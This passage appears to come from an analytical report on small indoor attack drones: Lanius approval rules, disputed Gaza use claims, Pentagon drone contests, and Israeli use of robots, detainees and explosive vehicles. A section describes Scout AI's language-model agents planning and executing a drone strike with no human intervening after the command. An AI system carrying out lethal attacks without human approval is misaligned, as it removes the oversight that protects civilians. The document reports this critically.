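Elbit's answer to these errors is that a person has to approve the attack. Yaron reports that the company stresses this even for a drone on autopilot, and IoT World Today's *Tiny AI Kamikaze Drone Packs a Punch* also says that Lanius will not attack an armed target unless an operator decides to.

Elbit Systems has worded the approval rule in different ways. In one version of the 2022 datasheet, it wrote that "human attack missions" require approval. In the other, all attack missions do, and the higher number in that version's file name suggests that it came later. The difference could matter because, according to Helfrich, Elbit also advertises Lanius for clearing blocked openings. Under the narrower wording, the drone might blow up a barricade without approval, even if a family were behind it. The newer LANIUS-X page requires a person both to operate the drone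 and to approve the attack.

The operator's approval is not an independent check, because he sees the same dim picture as the software. Elbit's display may also have already marked the man as a threat, which can make the operator less likely to question it. Even without such prompting, rescue workers in New York missed human remains on their screens. But an operator may know things the software doesn't, such as which window the shots came from or that a family lives upstairs, and he can decide to wait. His approval is most useful when he has such knowledge and time to use it, and adds very little when someone walks through a door and he has a second to respond.

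If a Lanius loses its radio link indoors, nobody can approve an attack. Helfrich suggests that the drone's autonomy could take over for some missions, but Elbit has not said whether it would. The strictest design would disarm the warhead as soon as the link fails.

### Reports of use in Gaza

The claim that Israel has used Lanius in Gaza originated with Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, a Geneva-based rights group, in *Gaza* (February 2024). The group names Lanius and the Matrice 600, a larger drone originally made for civilian use, and says the Israeli army fitted such drones with machine guns and missiles.

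This cannot be right for Lanius as Elbit describes it, because a machine gun weighs several times as much as the whole drone, which has a payload of 150 grams. The report also gives the drones a diameter of one metre, more than three times the width of Lanius. Its account of what they can do follows Elbit's datasheet almost point by point, including the lethal or non-lethal payloads, so that part probably came from the company's marketing and not from anything seen in Gaza.

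The attacks in the report do not fit Lanius either, because none involves a drone that flew up to someone and exploded. Most are shootings, including one in which a quadcopter shot a 13-year-old boy through an eighth-floor window, according to his father. In another attack, a drone fired a small missile at a man on an electric bicycle. These accounts may well be accurate about armed drones shooting people, but they are not evidence about Lanius.

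Later publications make the claim look better supported than it is, because they all rely on Euro-Med for it. Common Dreams repeated it when the report came out, and Hijazi and Nassar (2026) did so in September 2026. Syed, Bryant and colleagues (2026) also named Lanius in *Lethal Precision Without Accountability*, their investigation of the shooting of children in Gaza. They interviewed a retired US special forces officer who had regularly seen armed Israeli drones over aid sites, but he identified two other Elbit models. One of those can carry a rifle, so it fits the shootings far better than Lanius does.

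Elbit calls LANIUS-X "combat-proven" but names no user, place or date. The claim is still some evidence, because military customers can ask Elbit to back it up. Some version of the drone has probably flown in a war, where it may have attacked someone or only scouted.

The use of Lanius in Gaza or anywhere else remains unconfirmed, and Israel's silence does not settle whether it has been used. When NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024) appeared, the army had not answered repeated questions about whether it used sniper drones, and Israel was not giving outside journalists independent access to Gaza. An exploding drone would also leave little to identify. The War Zone's *Israel's FireFly Urban Warfare Drone Spotted In Jenin* places one of the first combat uses of FireFly, a comparable Israeli munition, in an operation in that West Bank city,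 but no such report exists for Lanius.

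## The Pentagon's purchase of attack drones for use indoors

Elbit has not named any army that uses Lanius, but the Pentagon publishes quantities and prices for its indoor attack drones before it picks the manufacturers. It started with a few hundred drones for its irregular-warfare office. In September 2026 it ranked five companies to supply about 30,000 small attack drones for close-quarters fighting, including inside buildings.

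### XTEND's two contracts

XTEND is an Israeli drone maker with an American subsidiary. In October 2022 the Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, a Pentagon office that develops equipment for special operations and similar work, gave it $8.9 million to develop a drone for use indoors and outdoors. Janes (2022) reported that the company would deliver "hundreds" of them by 2023. Even for 900 drones, the contract would come to nearly $10,000 per drone, including development and ground equipment.

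The drone, called XTENDER, weighed about 1.3 kilograms and had two levels of autonomy. A soldier could fly it manually with a one-handed controller while watching a laptop, a tablet or virtual reality goggles. He could also have it survey a room. The software recognised doors and windows, the soldier picked a window, and the drone flew in. One person could direct three drones this way. The first version carried only sensors. XTEND planned other payloads for 2023 but would not tell Janes what they were.

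The same office gave XTEND another $8.8 million in December 2024, this time for an armed drone, the Scorpio 500. According to Shephard Media's *XTEND wins contract for precision strike drone*, the company called it the first flying loitering munition that the Pentagon had approved for both indoor and outdoor use. The contract followed live-fire tests and safety evaluations. Such tests can show that a charge explodes when it should and not before, but they provide little evidence of whether a soldier using the drone will attack the right person. XTEND also said, without giving details, that the Israeli army used the drone widely.

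The Scorpio 500 carries up to 500 grams, more than three times as much as Lanius, and can fly for eight minutes with that load. At its top speed of 39 kilometres per hour, it needs about three minutes to reach a house 2 kilometres away, leaving about five minutes to search it. It would have less than 40 seconds left after flying its full range of 4.8 kilometres. Soldiers who want to search several rooms before deciding whether to attack therefore have to launch it from fairly close by.

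### A contest with a category for buildings

The Pentagon launched the Drone Dominance Program in December 2025 to buy cheap attack drones in large numbers. The program has $1.1 billion to spend over four rounds, called Gauntlets. In each round, soldiers fly the companies' drones, and the best performers receive orders. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the program aims to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

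In the first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in Georgia, one drone model had to do every task. That round led to orders for 30,000 drones worth about $150 million, or $5,000 each. DefenseScoop (2026) lists XTEND among the companies that took part but won no order.

The second round had separate categories for long-range strikes and close quarters. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, explained why in Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* while the change was still under discussion. He said it makes little sense to send a large, heavily loaded drone into a room deep inside a building, partly because of the risk to anyone else there.

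S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued through a Pentagon contracting scheme for prototypes, contains the official rules. A close-quarters drone had to find and attack targets, mainly people but also some light vehicles, less than 2 kilometres away in buildings, trenches, bunkers and tunnels. Its warhead had to weigh at least half a kilogram, and the rules give no upper limit. The drone also had to keep working when an enemy jammed its radio link or satellite signals.

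To pass the qualifying event in June, a drone carrying a practice charge had to approach a training building, enter through a window and reach an adjacent room despite radio interference like that in a city. Company pilots flew the drones at this stage. The task tested the first step of building clearance and a little of the second. Across both categories, 49 companies took part in the qualifier. Nineteen advanced to the Gauntlet, and each had about five weeks to deliver 120 drones for it.

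### Three winners or five

The terms changed during the spring. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* describes the plan officials had outlined by April, and the official rules differ from that plan in several ways.

| Close-quarters category | Earlier plan | Official rules |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 3 | About 5 |
| Orders, from first place down | 9,500; 8,500; 7,500 | 8,000; 7,000; 6,000; 5,000; 4,000 |
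| Total drones | 25,500 | 30,000 |
| Price per drone | At most $4,500 | Fixed at $3,500, plus $3,250 per munition |
| Who carries it | One soldier | A team or squad |

In July, Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2* still reported that three close-quarters and five long-range drones would win, with orders totalling 60,000. The article probably combined the number of winners from an earlier plan with the total from the official rules. Under the earlier plan, orders for the eight winners came to 56,000, while the official rules give 30,000 in each category, or 60,000 in total. The rules had provided for about five close-quarters winners since the spring, so the five companies later ranked in that category were not a last-minute expansion.

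An armed drone costs $6,750 under these rules, but only 60 percent of the drones must come with a munition, and a quarter of those munitions are for practice. If the Pentagon buys all 30,000 close-quarters drones on the minimum terms, it will pay about $164 million for 13,500 drones with live warheads, 4,500 with practice munitions, and 12,000 with no munition. Only one drone in five must have night vision, although the power is often off in buildings under attack.

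### Neros in first place

Gauntlet II took place in August at Fort Carson, Colorado. Soldiers trained on the drones for about three days, then flew them in scenarios that the companies had not seen in full. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* reports that the soldiers repeated part of each run after dark, and that separate tests exposed the drones to jamming and other defences.

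They flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies. That total covers both categories, and the Pentagon has not said how many flights went indoors. Twelve entries competed at close quarters, and five made the leaderboard:

| Place | Company | Order under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neros | 8,000 |
| 2 | ORQA US | 7,000 |
| 3 | XTEND Reality | 6,000 |
| 4 | Vector | 5,000 |
| 5 | ModalAI | 4,000 |

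The Pentagon seems to be keeping to these quantities. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports an order of 14,000 drones from Neros, which also came third in the long-range category. That matches 8,000 for first place and 6,000 for third. XTEND had won nothing in the first round. It may have benefited from a category that suited its experience, but it also had several months to improve its drone.

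Neros won with Archer AI, which it describes as a 10-inch drone. That figure normally refers to propeller diameter, and two 10-inch propellers side by side make a drone at least half a metre wide, compared with 29 centimetres for Lanius. Neros says it used the same platform in both categories, and the long-range category required a warhead of at least 2 kilograms. So a fairly large drone won the category that Metz had wanted for small, agile ones. Neros may have fitted a lighter charge for the close-quarters runs, but the result suggests that the soldiers did not need a tiny drone to get through the test buildings.

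The leaderboard is weak evidence of how well any of these drones works in a house. The Pentagon said in advance that it would keep the scoring method secret. Officials announced that all 11 long-range models flew 15 kilometres, compared with the first round, when only 24 percent of drones flew 10. They gave no comparable figure for how many close-quarters drones got through a window or hit their intended target.

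### The automation that the rules favoured

Entrants had to show stable flight, a wireless command link and a fuze that displayed whether the charge was safe or armed. They did not have to automate anything. However, the rules said that drones with advanced features should do better than ordinary FPV drones, which depend on a pilot's skill throughout. They listed several such features:

- **Lock-on and target recognition:** software that keeps the drone pointed at a target, or picks out possible targets in the picture.
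- **Control of several drones:** one operator directs a group, perhaps in simultaneous attacks.
- **Autonomous behaviour:** the drone flies to a search area, avoids obstacles or carries on with its mission after losing the command link.

Noel Stoehr, a soldier who flew an attack drone at an Army demonstration, says in DVIDS's *6-56 ADA validates counter-UAS capabilities during demonstration* that keeping the target centred gets difficult as the drone closes in, because the camera is not stabilised. Lock-on software keeps the target centred for the operator, who first marks a patch of the picture, such as a man's chest. The software finds the most similar patch in each new frame and steers to keep it in the middle until impact. Archer AI has a version of this feature, which Neros says lets the drone fly itself to a target the operator has selected.

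Lock-on alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, but it can still lead the drone to attack the wrong person. A simple tracker follows a pattern of light and dark and cannot identify people, so it may switch to someone else if two people cross paths in a dim room. If the radio link has failed by then, the operator cannot call off the attack.

A drone that can both recognize targets and continue without a link is a bigger step, because it could lose contact at the window, find a human shape in the next room and attack it without anyone having chosen that person. The rules do not call for this combination, and the "mission" that a drone continues may be only a search or the flight to a marked target. But they do not limit what the drone may do after the link drops. Pentagon policy separately requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before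 the military develops or uses them.

An operator who controls several drones has less time for each decision. If three drones each reach a new room every 30 seconds, the operator has an average of 10 seconds to work out who is in each room. The rules describe these features as ways to reduce the operator's mental workload. They do reduce the work of flying, but whether they also reduce the work of identifying people depends on how good the recognition software is, and no error rates for these drones are public.

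### Civilians are missing from the rules

The rules contain no mention of civilians in the test buildings or of points lost for attacking the wrong person. For long-range strikes, soldiers had to "correctly identify" enemy assets. At close quarters, where the targets were mainly people, the rules refer to clearing buildings, acquiring targets and engaging them. The rules give heavy weight to deployment speed, mission tempo, strike accuracy and operator workload.

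The omission matters because teams can score higher by rushing if mistakes carry no penalty. In a test house with six dummy gunmen and four dummy residents, one team might hit all six gunmen and one resident in 10 minutes. Another team might check every figure more carefully, hit only the six gunmen and take 15 minutes. If the judges count only gunmen and time, the first team wins.

Under the contest rules, a company deciding in May what to improve had good reasons to make its drone faster, but none to help the operator tell a gunman from a tenant. The judges may still have taken this distinction into account, since the scenarios were secret and could have included people whom soldiers were not supposed to attack. Soldiers must also follow the law of war, whatever a contest rewards.

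The Drone Dominance Program held a separate competition for warheads and offered the winners help with a military weapons safety review. The contest rules required live munitions to pass that review or receive a waiver before Gauntlet II. The review does not cover the risk of killing the wrong person.

The Pentagon has written such a requirement for another weapon. In a request for software to help a remotely controlled gun shoot down drones, the Defense Innovation Unit asked for better target discrimination to limit collateral damage, and for a human in the loop. The same office helps run Drone Dominance, but the close-quarters rules contain no equivalent requirement for target discrimination, even though the targets there are mostly people.

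### A strike by AI agents and a hunt with approval

None of the contest's published results shows a drone attacking without a person's decision. Scout AI, an American start-up, has gone further in a demonstration at a military site in central California, which Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes from a report in Wired. Its software uses models of the kind that run chatbots, retrained for military planning and for interpreting sensor data:

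1. Someone entered a command into the company's planning system, Fury Orchestrator.
2. A large model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, planned the mission and divided it up.
3. Smaller models, with about 10 billion parameters each, ran on an off-road vehicle and on drones. They turned the plan into instructions for the software that drives and flies the machines.
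4. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones.
5. The drones headed for an unarmed truck that served as the target, and one of them blew it up.

Nobody intervened between the command and the explosion. The system fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon unless the command singled out that particular truck. Finding a truck outdoors is also much easier than finding a gunman in a flat, who may hide, surrender or look like a tenant.

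Collin Otis, Scout AI's technology chief, says the software is designed to follow set rules of engagement and international law, including the Geneva Conventions. To follow those rules, the software must be able to tell when they apply, for example by recognizing that a man is wounded and must be spared. The company says it needs at least another year of development before deployment.

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, thinks the US military has to use AI to stay competitive. But he worries that it's hard to verify that AI models behave reliably and securely, given that civilian versions sometimes fail at much simpler jobs such as online shopping. A single demonstration provides very little evidence of reliability. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system succeeds at least 95 percent of the time, its makers would need 59 successful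 trials in a row, in places like those where soldiers will use it. Testing a language model is harder because two commands that mean the same thing can produce different plans.

The Army has hired Scout AI for the more modest task of making existing infantry vehicles drive themselves. Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles* reports that Scout AI, Forterra and Overland AI share about $15.5 million for the work.

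In mid-October 2026, DARPA tested four ground vehicles that worked as a team to search rolling country for enemy forces at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, but a human operator had to approve every engagement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The trial shows that vehicles can share much of the searching while a person keeps the decision to attack. Because it was held outdoors against simulated threats, it does not show how carefully an operator would check each request while their unit was under fire.

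### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a single command under a four-star officer that is meant to spread such weapons through the armed forces. He also announced an interim effort called Project Agincourt. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, "when possible, combat", to decide which ones to buy in large numbers.

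Combat is a good test of whether a drone can survive jamming and rough handling, but soldiers may never learn who was in the room, which makes it hard to judge whether the drone attacked the right people. An exercise with actors in the rooms would measure that better, because the organisers know who everyone is.

The command should be operational by 1 October 2027 (ExecutiveGov, 2026). For now it "remains a concept", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers that Hegseth described may need new legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with authority to run operational tests. In the meantime, an office under Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit,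 coordinates spending and testing.

The contest's next round, planned for October 2026, is for reusable drones that drop bombs, and no results have appeared. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the round's list of possible targets includes people and that automated target recognition is again desirable. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the contracting page for companies, shows that the third Gauntlet will keep the close-quarters category, with urban and underground settings. The Pentagon has also given entrants a document on software safety for armed drones, which the second round's rules barely covered.

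## Searching houses and tunnels in Gaza

Hegseth wants to test autonomous systems in combat, and Israeli officials say their army has already done so in Gaza. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army sent small drones, robots and dogs with cameras into buildings and tunnels where gunmen might be waiting. According to soldiers and former detainees, it also forced captured Palestinians to go in first. Later it used many remotely driven vehicles full of explosives, which can destroy a building without anyone searching it first.

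Yaron Sarig, who runs the Israel Ministry of Defense's AI and autonomy programmes, speaks of "tens of thousands of autonomous systems" in the ministry's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025). He does not define "autonomous", and the figure probably includes many quadcopters that soldiers steer by hand. An Israeli military official told the news agency AFP, in a report on TRT World, that the army had used robotic tools for more than a decade, "but in very small numbers".

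### Quadcopters in rooms and tunnels

Small quadcopters are the simplest of these machines and have the best evidence behind them. In the first months of the war, Lieber reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Small Drones Are Helping Israel Navigate the Urban Battlefield in Gaza* that the army had found them to be the cheapest and most effective way to explore tunnels. Soldiers also flew them into buildings before entering. Military officials credited the drones with keeping casualties down, which is believable, but they gave no figures.

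Many of these drones were ordinary commercial models. Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that one reserve brigade, the 55th Paratroopers, bought more than a hundred. Its soldiers used drones to look for bombs and enemy positions and to check buildings before advancing. When they found gunmen, they directed fire at them or, in some cases, used the drone to talk to people who wanted to surrender. The army also issued the FireFly munition, called Maoz in Hebrew, to all its ground forces. The FireFly carries a warhead, but soldiers often used it only as a camera.

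Chávez and Swed argue that small drones are among the best tools for limiting civilian casualties, because commanders who see more before firing make fewer mistakes. They don't compare attacks with and without drones. Swed served in the Israeli special forces, and the article draws partly on an advertisement for XTEND's indoor drone. Their reasoning holds when a soldier decides not to fire because of what the drone shows. But they also praise an experimental Israeli unit for killing enemies quickly after spotting them, and, as with Lanius, that speed leaves less time to notice an error.

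Maintaining radio contact was the main difficulty underground, as it had been in DARPA's competition. One Israeli answer was the Rooster, a drone inside a wheeled cage that can roll along a tunnel floor and fly over obstacles. A representative of its maker, Robotican, told Rozouvan and Williams that the Israeli army uses it, in *Robotican's Rooster hybrid UAS used by US' DEA, Israel's IDF*. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but a senior Israeli defence official also confirmed the use of Robotican's drone to AFP. The official said that soldiers sent it into tunnels "to see as far as the communication lets you", according to Anderson (2024), in *Israel deploys new military AI in Gaza war*. Several quadcopters could extend that distance by passing the signal along a chain.

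The official's remark suggests that an operator normally stayed in contact and watched the video. Anderson reports that the drones used AI to detect humans, and Lieber says they could build three-dimensional maps. Neither says how often a drone chose its own route, as Shield AI claims Nova did, or describes a search drone choosing whom to attack. A person the software detected in Gaza's tunnels could be a hostage.

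### Robot dogs and real ones

Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the Philadelphia company Ghost Robotics, attracted the most attention. *Gaza becomes Israel's testing ground for military robots* (Cohen, 2024, in Haaretz) says that soldiers used it mainly to check buildings, open ground and tunnels for bombs and gunmen. It could carry a Rooster on its back and release it at a window or a flight of steps. Several of the robot dogs were damaged or destroyed, and each loss may have spared an animal or a soldier.

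There were never many of these robots. According to Cohen, donors paid for the first four and the Defence Ministry then bought more, at a price of $150,000 each. Chávez and Swed count three donated machines and put the price at $130,000. Each robot weighs 51 kilograms, so soldiers have trouble bringing it to the house they want to search. The maker says it can walk 10 kilometres, but that range is of little use if the radio link fails after the robot turns two corners.

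Tracked robots were more widespread. *Inside the IDF's robotic arsenal* (Elmakies, 2024) describes two, based on material from the army's website. Talon, which seems to be a version of the American bomb-disposal robot, handles explosives and moves obstacles. RONI is smaller, climbs stairs on short extra legs and goes into tunnels and alleys too narrow for Talon. An officer says that at a booby-trapped building "our robots take the first risk".

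Both robots are remotely operated, but the officer in charge of the robotics division also says that Talon "autonomously identifies and neutralizes wiring and explosive components". This is probably loose wording, since the rest of the article describes people operating the robots from a safe distance. If Talon could disarm bombs without a specialist, the army would surely have emphasized it more.

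Roboteam's 13-kilogram MTGR robot has an arm and can climb stairs, and Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, also reports that the army used it in Hamas tunnels. The manufacturer told Israel Hayom (2025) that robotic systems had "eliminated safe havens for enemy forces". That claim is not credible. Two months after Israel Hayom published it, Hamas fighters killed four soldiers in an attack on a tank in Gaza City.

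The army also has a dog unit, Oketz. According to the Modern War Institute, Oketz buys about 70 dogs a year and trains each for up to two years for a job such as attacking people, finding explosives or working underground. A dog can move through a dark house without a radio link and smell a bomb that a camera would miss, but its handler outside knows much less about what it has found. Soldiers sometimes fixed a camera to the dog, but John Spencer writes for the Modern War Institute that they rarely did this in tunnels because too many dogs might die in booby traps.

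Spencer also describes how the army became less cautious about entering tunnels. In early November 2023, a booby-trapped entrance killed five soldiers. At that stage, the army sent people underground only after robots, drones or dogs had searched. Units had to stop at every suspected shaft and wait for specialist engineers, and many of the shafts turned out to be wells. In Khan Younis, Brigadier General Dan Goldfus got permission to change this approach and sent commandos and engineers into uncleared tunnels while other troops attacked on the surface.

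Spencer considers this a breakthrough because Hamas no longer decided when and where to fight. With this approach, one of the army's best-equipped divisions chose to send people in first. A slow search gives the enemy time to leave or set more traps, and Goldfus judged that delay worse than the risk to soldiers.

### The hostages in Shejaiya

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a neighbourhood of Gaza City, shot dead the Israeli hostages Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz, who had escaped their captors. According to the Israel Defense Forces' *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), published two weeks later, the men were walking shirtless and one was waving a white flag. A soldier with a limited view took them for a threat and fired, killing two, and the third fled.

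About 15 minutes later, the battalion commander heard someone shouting for help in Hebrew. He ordered his men to hold fire and called to the man to come towards them. The man came out of a building. Two soldiers had not heard the order over the noise of a tank, and they killed him.

Five days earlier, on 10 December, the army had been very close to the hostages. Soldiers from a reconnaissance battalion broke into a building in Shejaiya and sent in an Oketz dog, with a camera on its body, to sniff for explosives. Gunmen inside shot the dog, and in the battle that followed, Israeli commanders heard voices from the building crying "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew. They thought Hamas was trying to lure them in, as it had done before, and the engineers suspected the building was full of explosives. The soldiers withdrew and called in fire from tanks and helicopters. The hostages survived and probably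 escaped after the attack killed their captors.

The dog's camera had recorded the hostages' voices. Israel National News' *The three hostages accidentally killed by IDF fire* says that Shamriz had served with the army's tunnel engineers and knew how the dogs worked, so he shouted towards the camera that there were hostages there. The dog lay dead in the building, and soldiers recovered the camera only after they had shot the three men.

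Also on 10 December, soldiers found a note with the word "Help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, next to a Hamas member's identity card, and took it for bait. On the morning of 14 December, a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres from where the men died the next day. The army suspected a trap because there were blue barrels nearby, which soldiers had also seen at booby-trapped sites.

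The delay in recovering the camera explains only part of the disaster. If it had transmitted live, an officer outside would have heard the hostages' voices, but it's unclear whether he would have acted differently. Commanders at the building had already heard cries for help and dismissed them, and the footage never showed the hostages. A recording would have been more useful over the following days, when an intelligence officer could have replayed it in a quiet room and compared the voices with those of known hostages. A radio link would have helped, and a robot usually has one. But the men died even though the drone that filmed the signs evidently delivered its pictures in time.

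The soldiers had reason to be suspicious, because Hamas had used Hebrew cries as bait before. That makes any one cry weak evidence of a hostage, but several clues together can still be strong evidence. An officer might first put the odds that hostages are nearby at 1 to 30, and judge each clue four times as likely to appear if they are there as if they are not. One clue would then raise the chance to about 12 percent, which he might reasonably treat as a probable trap. The note, the cries and the signs together would raise it to about 68 percent. This assumes the clues are independent, and a Hamas unit trying to deceive the soldiers could have produced all three. Still, nobody could judge the clues together until someone had collected them, and the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, afterwards called for better reporting of possible signs of hostages between the field and headquarters.

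News accounts disagree with the inquiry on some details. CNN's Michaelis, Pokharel and Carey report in *Israeli military dog captured hostages' voices on camera* that the army located the video on a Tuesday, which would be 19 December. The Times of Israel's *'We failed in our mission,' IDF chief acknowledges* gives 18 December for the recovery of the camera. Ynet, an Israeli news site, writes that soldiers entered the building after the dog's death and killed four gunmen, while the inquiry says the force held back because of the suspected explosives. An early report in Israel Hayom (2023) placed the dog in the building where the hostages later died, which the inquiry does not support. These differences don't affect the main point, that the army had the recording only after the shooting.

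The army judged the soldiers less harshly in its last statement than in its first. DW reported that an official said the day after the shooting that it was "against our rules of engagement". In his summary at the end of December, Halevi agreed that the shooting should not have happened and that the soldiers should have confirmed who the men were, since they carried a white flag and did not move threateningly. But he said that there was no malice and that the soldiers had acted correctly as they understood the event at the time. He told commanders to make their troops more aware that hostages might be in the area.

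### Palestinians with cameras

The Associated Press based its May 2025 report *Israeli use of human shields in Gaza was systematic* on interviews with seven Palestinians and two members of the Israeli military. Ayman Abu Hamadan, 36, said that soldiers dressed him in army fatigues, fixed a camera to his forehead and forced him into houses to check for bombs or gunmen, threatening to kill him if he refused. He said he did this for 17 days in the summer of 2024. At night soldiers left him tied up in a dark room, and when one unit finished with him, it handed him to another.

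Masoud Abu Saeed said he did the same work for two weeks in Khan Younis in March 2024, wearing a first responder's vest and carrying a phone, a hammer and a chain cutter. During one search he ran into his brother, whom another unit was using. In the West Bank, Hazar Estity said soldiers took her from her home in the Jenin refugee camp and made her film the inside of several apartments before they entered. In an earlier report, The Media Line's *IDF Units in Northern Gaza Used Palestinian Detainees as Human Shields*, Mohammed Saad, 20, said soldiers made him and two other men photograph the insides of dangerous buildings.

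The Associated Press uses the common term for this practice, "human shields". In the narrow sense, a human shield protects soldiers because the enemy hesitates to fire at a civilian. These people say that soldiers made them search, which is the job the army gives its quadcopters and robot dogs. International law forbids both using civilians as shields and forcing them to search.

The Israeli witnesses described an organised practice. Soldiers heard orders over the radio to "bring a mosquito", meaning a Palestinian. An officer recalled a planning meeting in 2024 at which a brigade commander showed his superior a slide with the words "get a mosquito". The officer served in Gaza for nine months and said that, by the time he left, every infantry unit was sending a Palestinian into houses ahead of its own soldiers. A sergeant said that his unit objected and that a high-ranking officer told the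 men not to worry about humanitarian law. The unit then used a 16-year-old boy and a 30-year-old man for a few days.

The officer knew of two deaths. In one, soldiers did not know that another unit was using a man and shot him as he ran into a house. In the other, a man passed out in a tunnel. After the shooting, the officer recommended in a report that such people wear army clothing so that Israeli troops would recognise them, though it would also have made them look like soldiers to Hamas gunmen.

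The Israeli army says that it strictly prohibits using civilians as shields or otherwise coercing them into operations, and that it regularly repeats these orders to its troops. It told the Associated Press that it was investigating several cases but gave no details, and it did not answer questions about how common the practice was or what commanders had ordered. Israel's Supreme Court outlawed the practice in 2005. Israeli officials also accuse Hamas of using civilians as shields by hiding its fighters among them. Even if this is true, forcing a detainee to enter a building would still be unlawful.

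The evidence that this happened repeatedly is strong. The Palestinians gave similar accounts from different months and places, and the Israeli witnesses admitted things that could get them prosecuted. The whistleblower group Breaking the Silence also supplied a photograph that it says shows two soldiers behind Palestinian detainees they were sending to clear a house near Gaza City. The officer's claim about "every infantry unit" is much less certain, because one man cannot have seen them all. Nobody has counted the searches, so the share of houses that a Palestinian, a soldier or a drone entered first is unknown.

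In these accounts, the person who went in was a Palestinian detainee. Companies that sell search robots usually assume that it would be a soldier if there were no robot. The army had Roosters and robot dogs in Gaza by early 2024, but they did not prevent the use of Palestinians, which became widespread by the middle of that year, according to the soldiers who spoke to the Associated Press.

The soldiers said they did this because it sped up operations, saved ammunition and spared the combat dogs. "People saw how effective and easy it was", the officer said. The unit paid nothing for a captive, and he could do things a small drone cannot, such as opening a closed door, climbing over furniture, cutting a chain and digging where somebody suspected a tunnel.

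More machines might have reduced the temptation to use Palestinians for searches. If soldiers used them partly to protect dogs, they saw people and dogs as substitutes, and a unit with a cheap quadcopter that worked well would have had less reason to seize anyone. But soldiers would have had the same incentive for searches that involved closed doors or digging. An officer whose unit has a robot can also still give an illegal order to use a detainee when that is easier.

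Soldiers also seem to have faced little prospect of punishment. In an August 2026 story about a different killing, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Israeli officials say their justice system can deal with violations by troops, while rights groups say it almost never holds soldiers accountable. The army does not appear to have published the results of its investigations into forced searches.

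### Demolition in place of a search

The Israeli army also removed threats from buildings without searching them. It packed explosives into old M113s, tracked armoured vehicles that used to carry infantry, then drove them to their targets by remote control and blew them up. Ynet's *How IDF uses explosive-laden APCs to clear booby-trapped areas in Gaza* says each vehicle carried tons of explosives. One tonne is more than 2,000 times the charge that killed Micah Johnson in Dallas. One evening, people felt the blasts in Tel Aviv, about 70 kilometres from Gaza City.

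People in Gaza call the vehicles "booby-trapped robots", Rapaport reports in *Israel to flood Gaza City with explosive-laden robots, report says*. The vehicles involve very little robotics. Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes remote-control systems for vehicles, advertises unmanned M113s and bulldozers as part of a "robotic combat task force", Lappin reports in *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system*. But a person chooses where the explosive vehicle goes and when it explodes, so it would not be an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. Its use shows that an army can cause great destruction even when people make every decision.

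The first signs of the method came in 2024. The National (2024) described images of wrecked M113s without the extra side armour that would protect a crew. It also cited an Israeli officer who told Haaretz that the army sometimes used the vehicles as guided bombs to blow up buildings at sites that "needed to be exposed". The army had done this in Rafah, where it levelled whole neighbourhoods to create buffer zones.

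By June 2025, Israeli sources were describing the use of the vehicles as standard procedure, according to The Jerusalem Post. Before the offensive on Gaza City that autumn, officers told the newspaper that use of the vehicles had tripled, and it also reported that soldiers had seen hundreds of them moving towards the border. JNS, a Jewish news agency, cited an Army Radio correspondent who wrote that they were being used on an "industrial scale", especially at night. Reuters later confirmed that the army had deployed them widely in the weeks before the ceasefire of 10 October 2025.

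Nobody outside the army knows how many buildings the vehicles destroyed. Reuters used drone footage and satellite images to show that the vehicles, air strikes and armoured bulldozers had together levelled large parts of Gaza City, but a satellite image of a collapsed block does not reveal which of the three brought it down.

The army says it used the vehicles because Hamas had filled streets and buildings with bombs. A large explosion nearby can set those off or bury them before soldiers arrive. The army estimates that the vehicles neutralised thousands of charges and saved many soldiers' lives. They probably did save many lives, given how often booby traps had killed soldiers earlier in the war. The number of charges is harder to trust, since the blast destroys most of the evidence and the army has not explained how it counted.

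Soldiers also call blowing up a building "clearing" it. This skips four of the six steps in building clearance, from mapping the rooms to deciding about a particular person. If someone is still inside, such as an old man who cannot walk or a hostage in the cellar, the explosion kills him and the soldiers may never find out. Leaflets and telephone warnings can reduce that risk, but they don't show that a building is empty. A quadcopter could at least fly through the open rooms first. It is unclear from the available accounts how often the army used one this way.

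Critics of the army's new technology complain of inaccuracy, too little human oversight and possible violations of international law, according to the AFP report on TRT World. The legal problem with the explosive vehicles is the choice of target. A house full of bombs can be a lawful target, but neighbouring houses usually are not. The Hague Regulations of 1907 also forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it.

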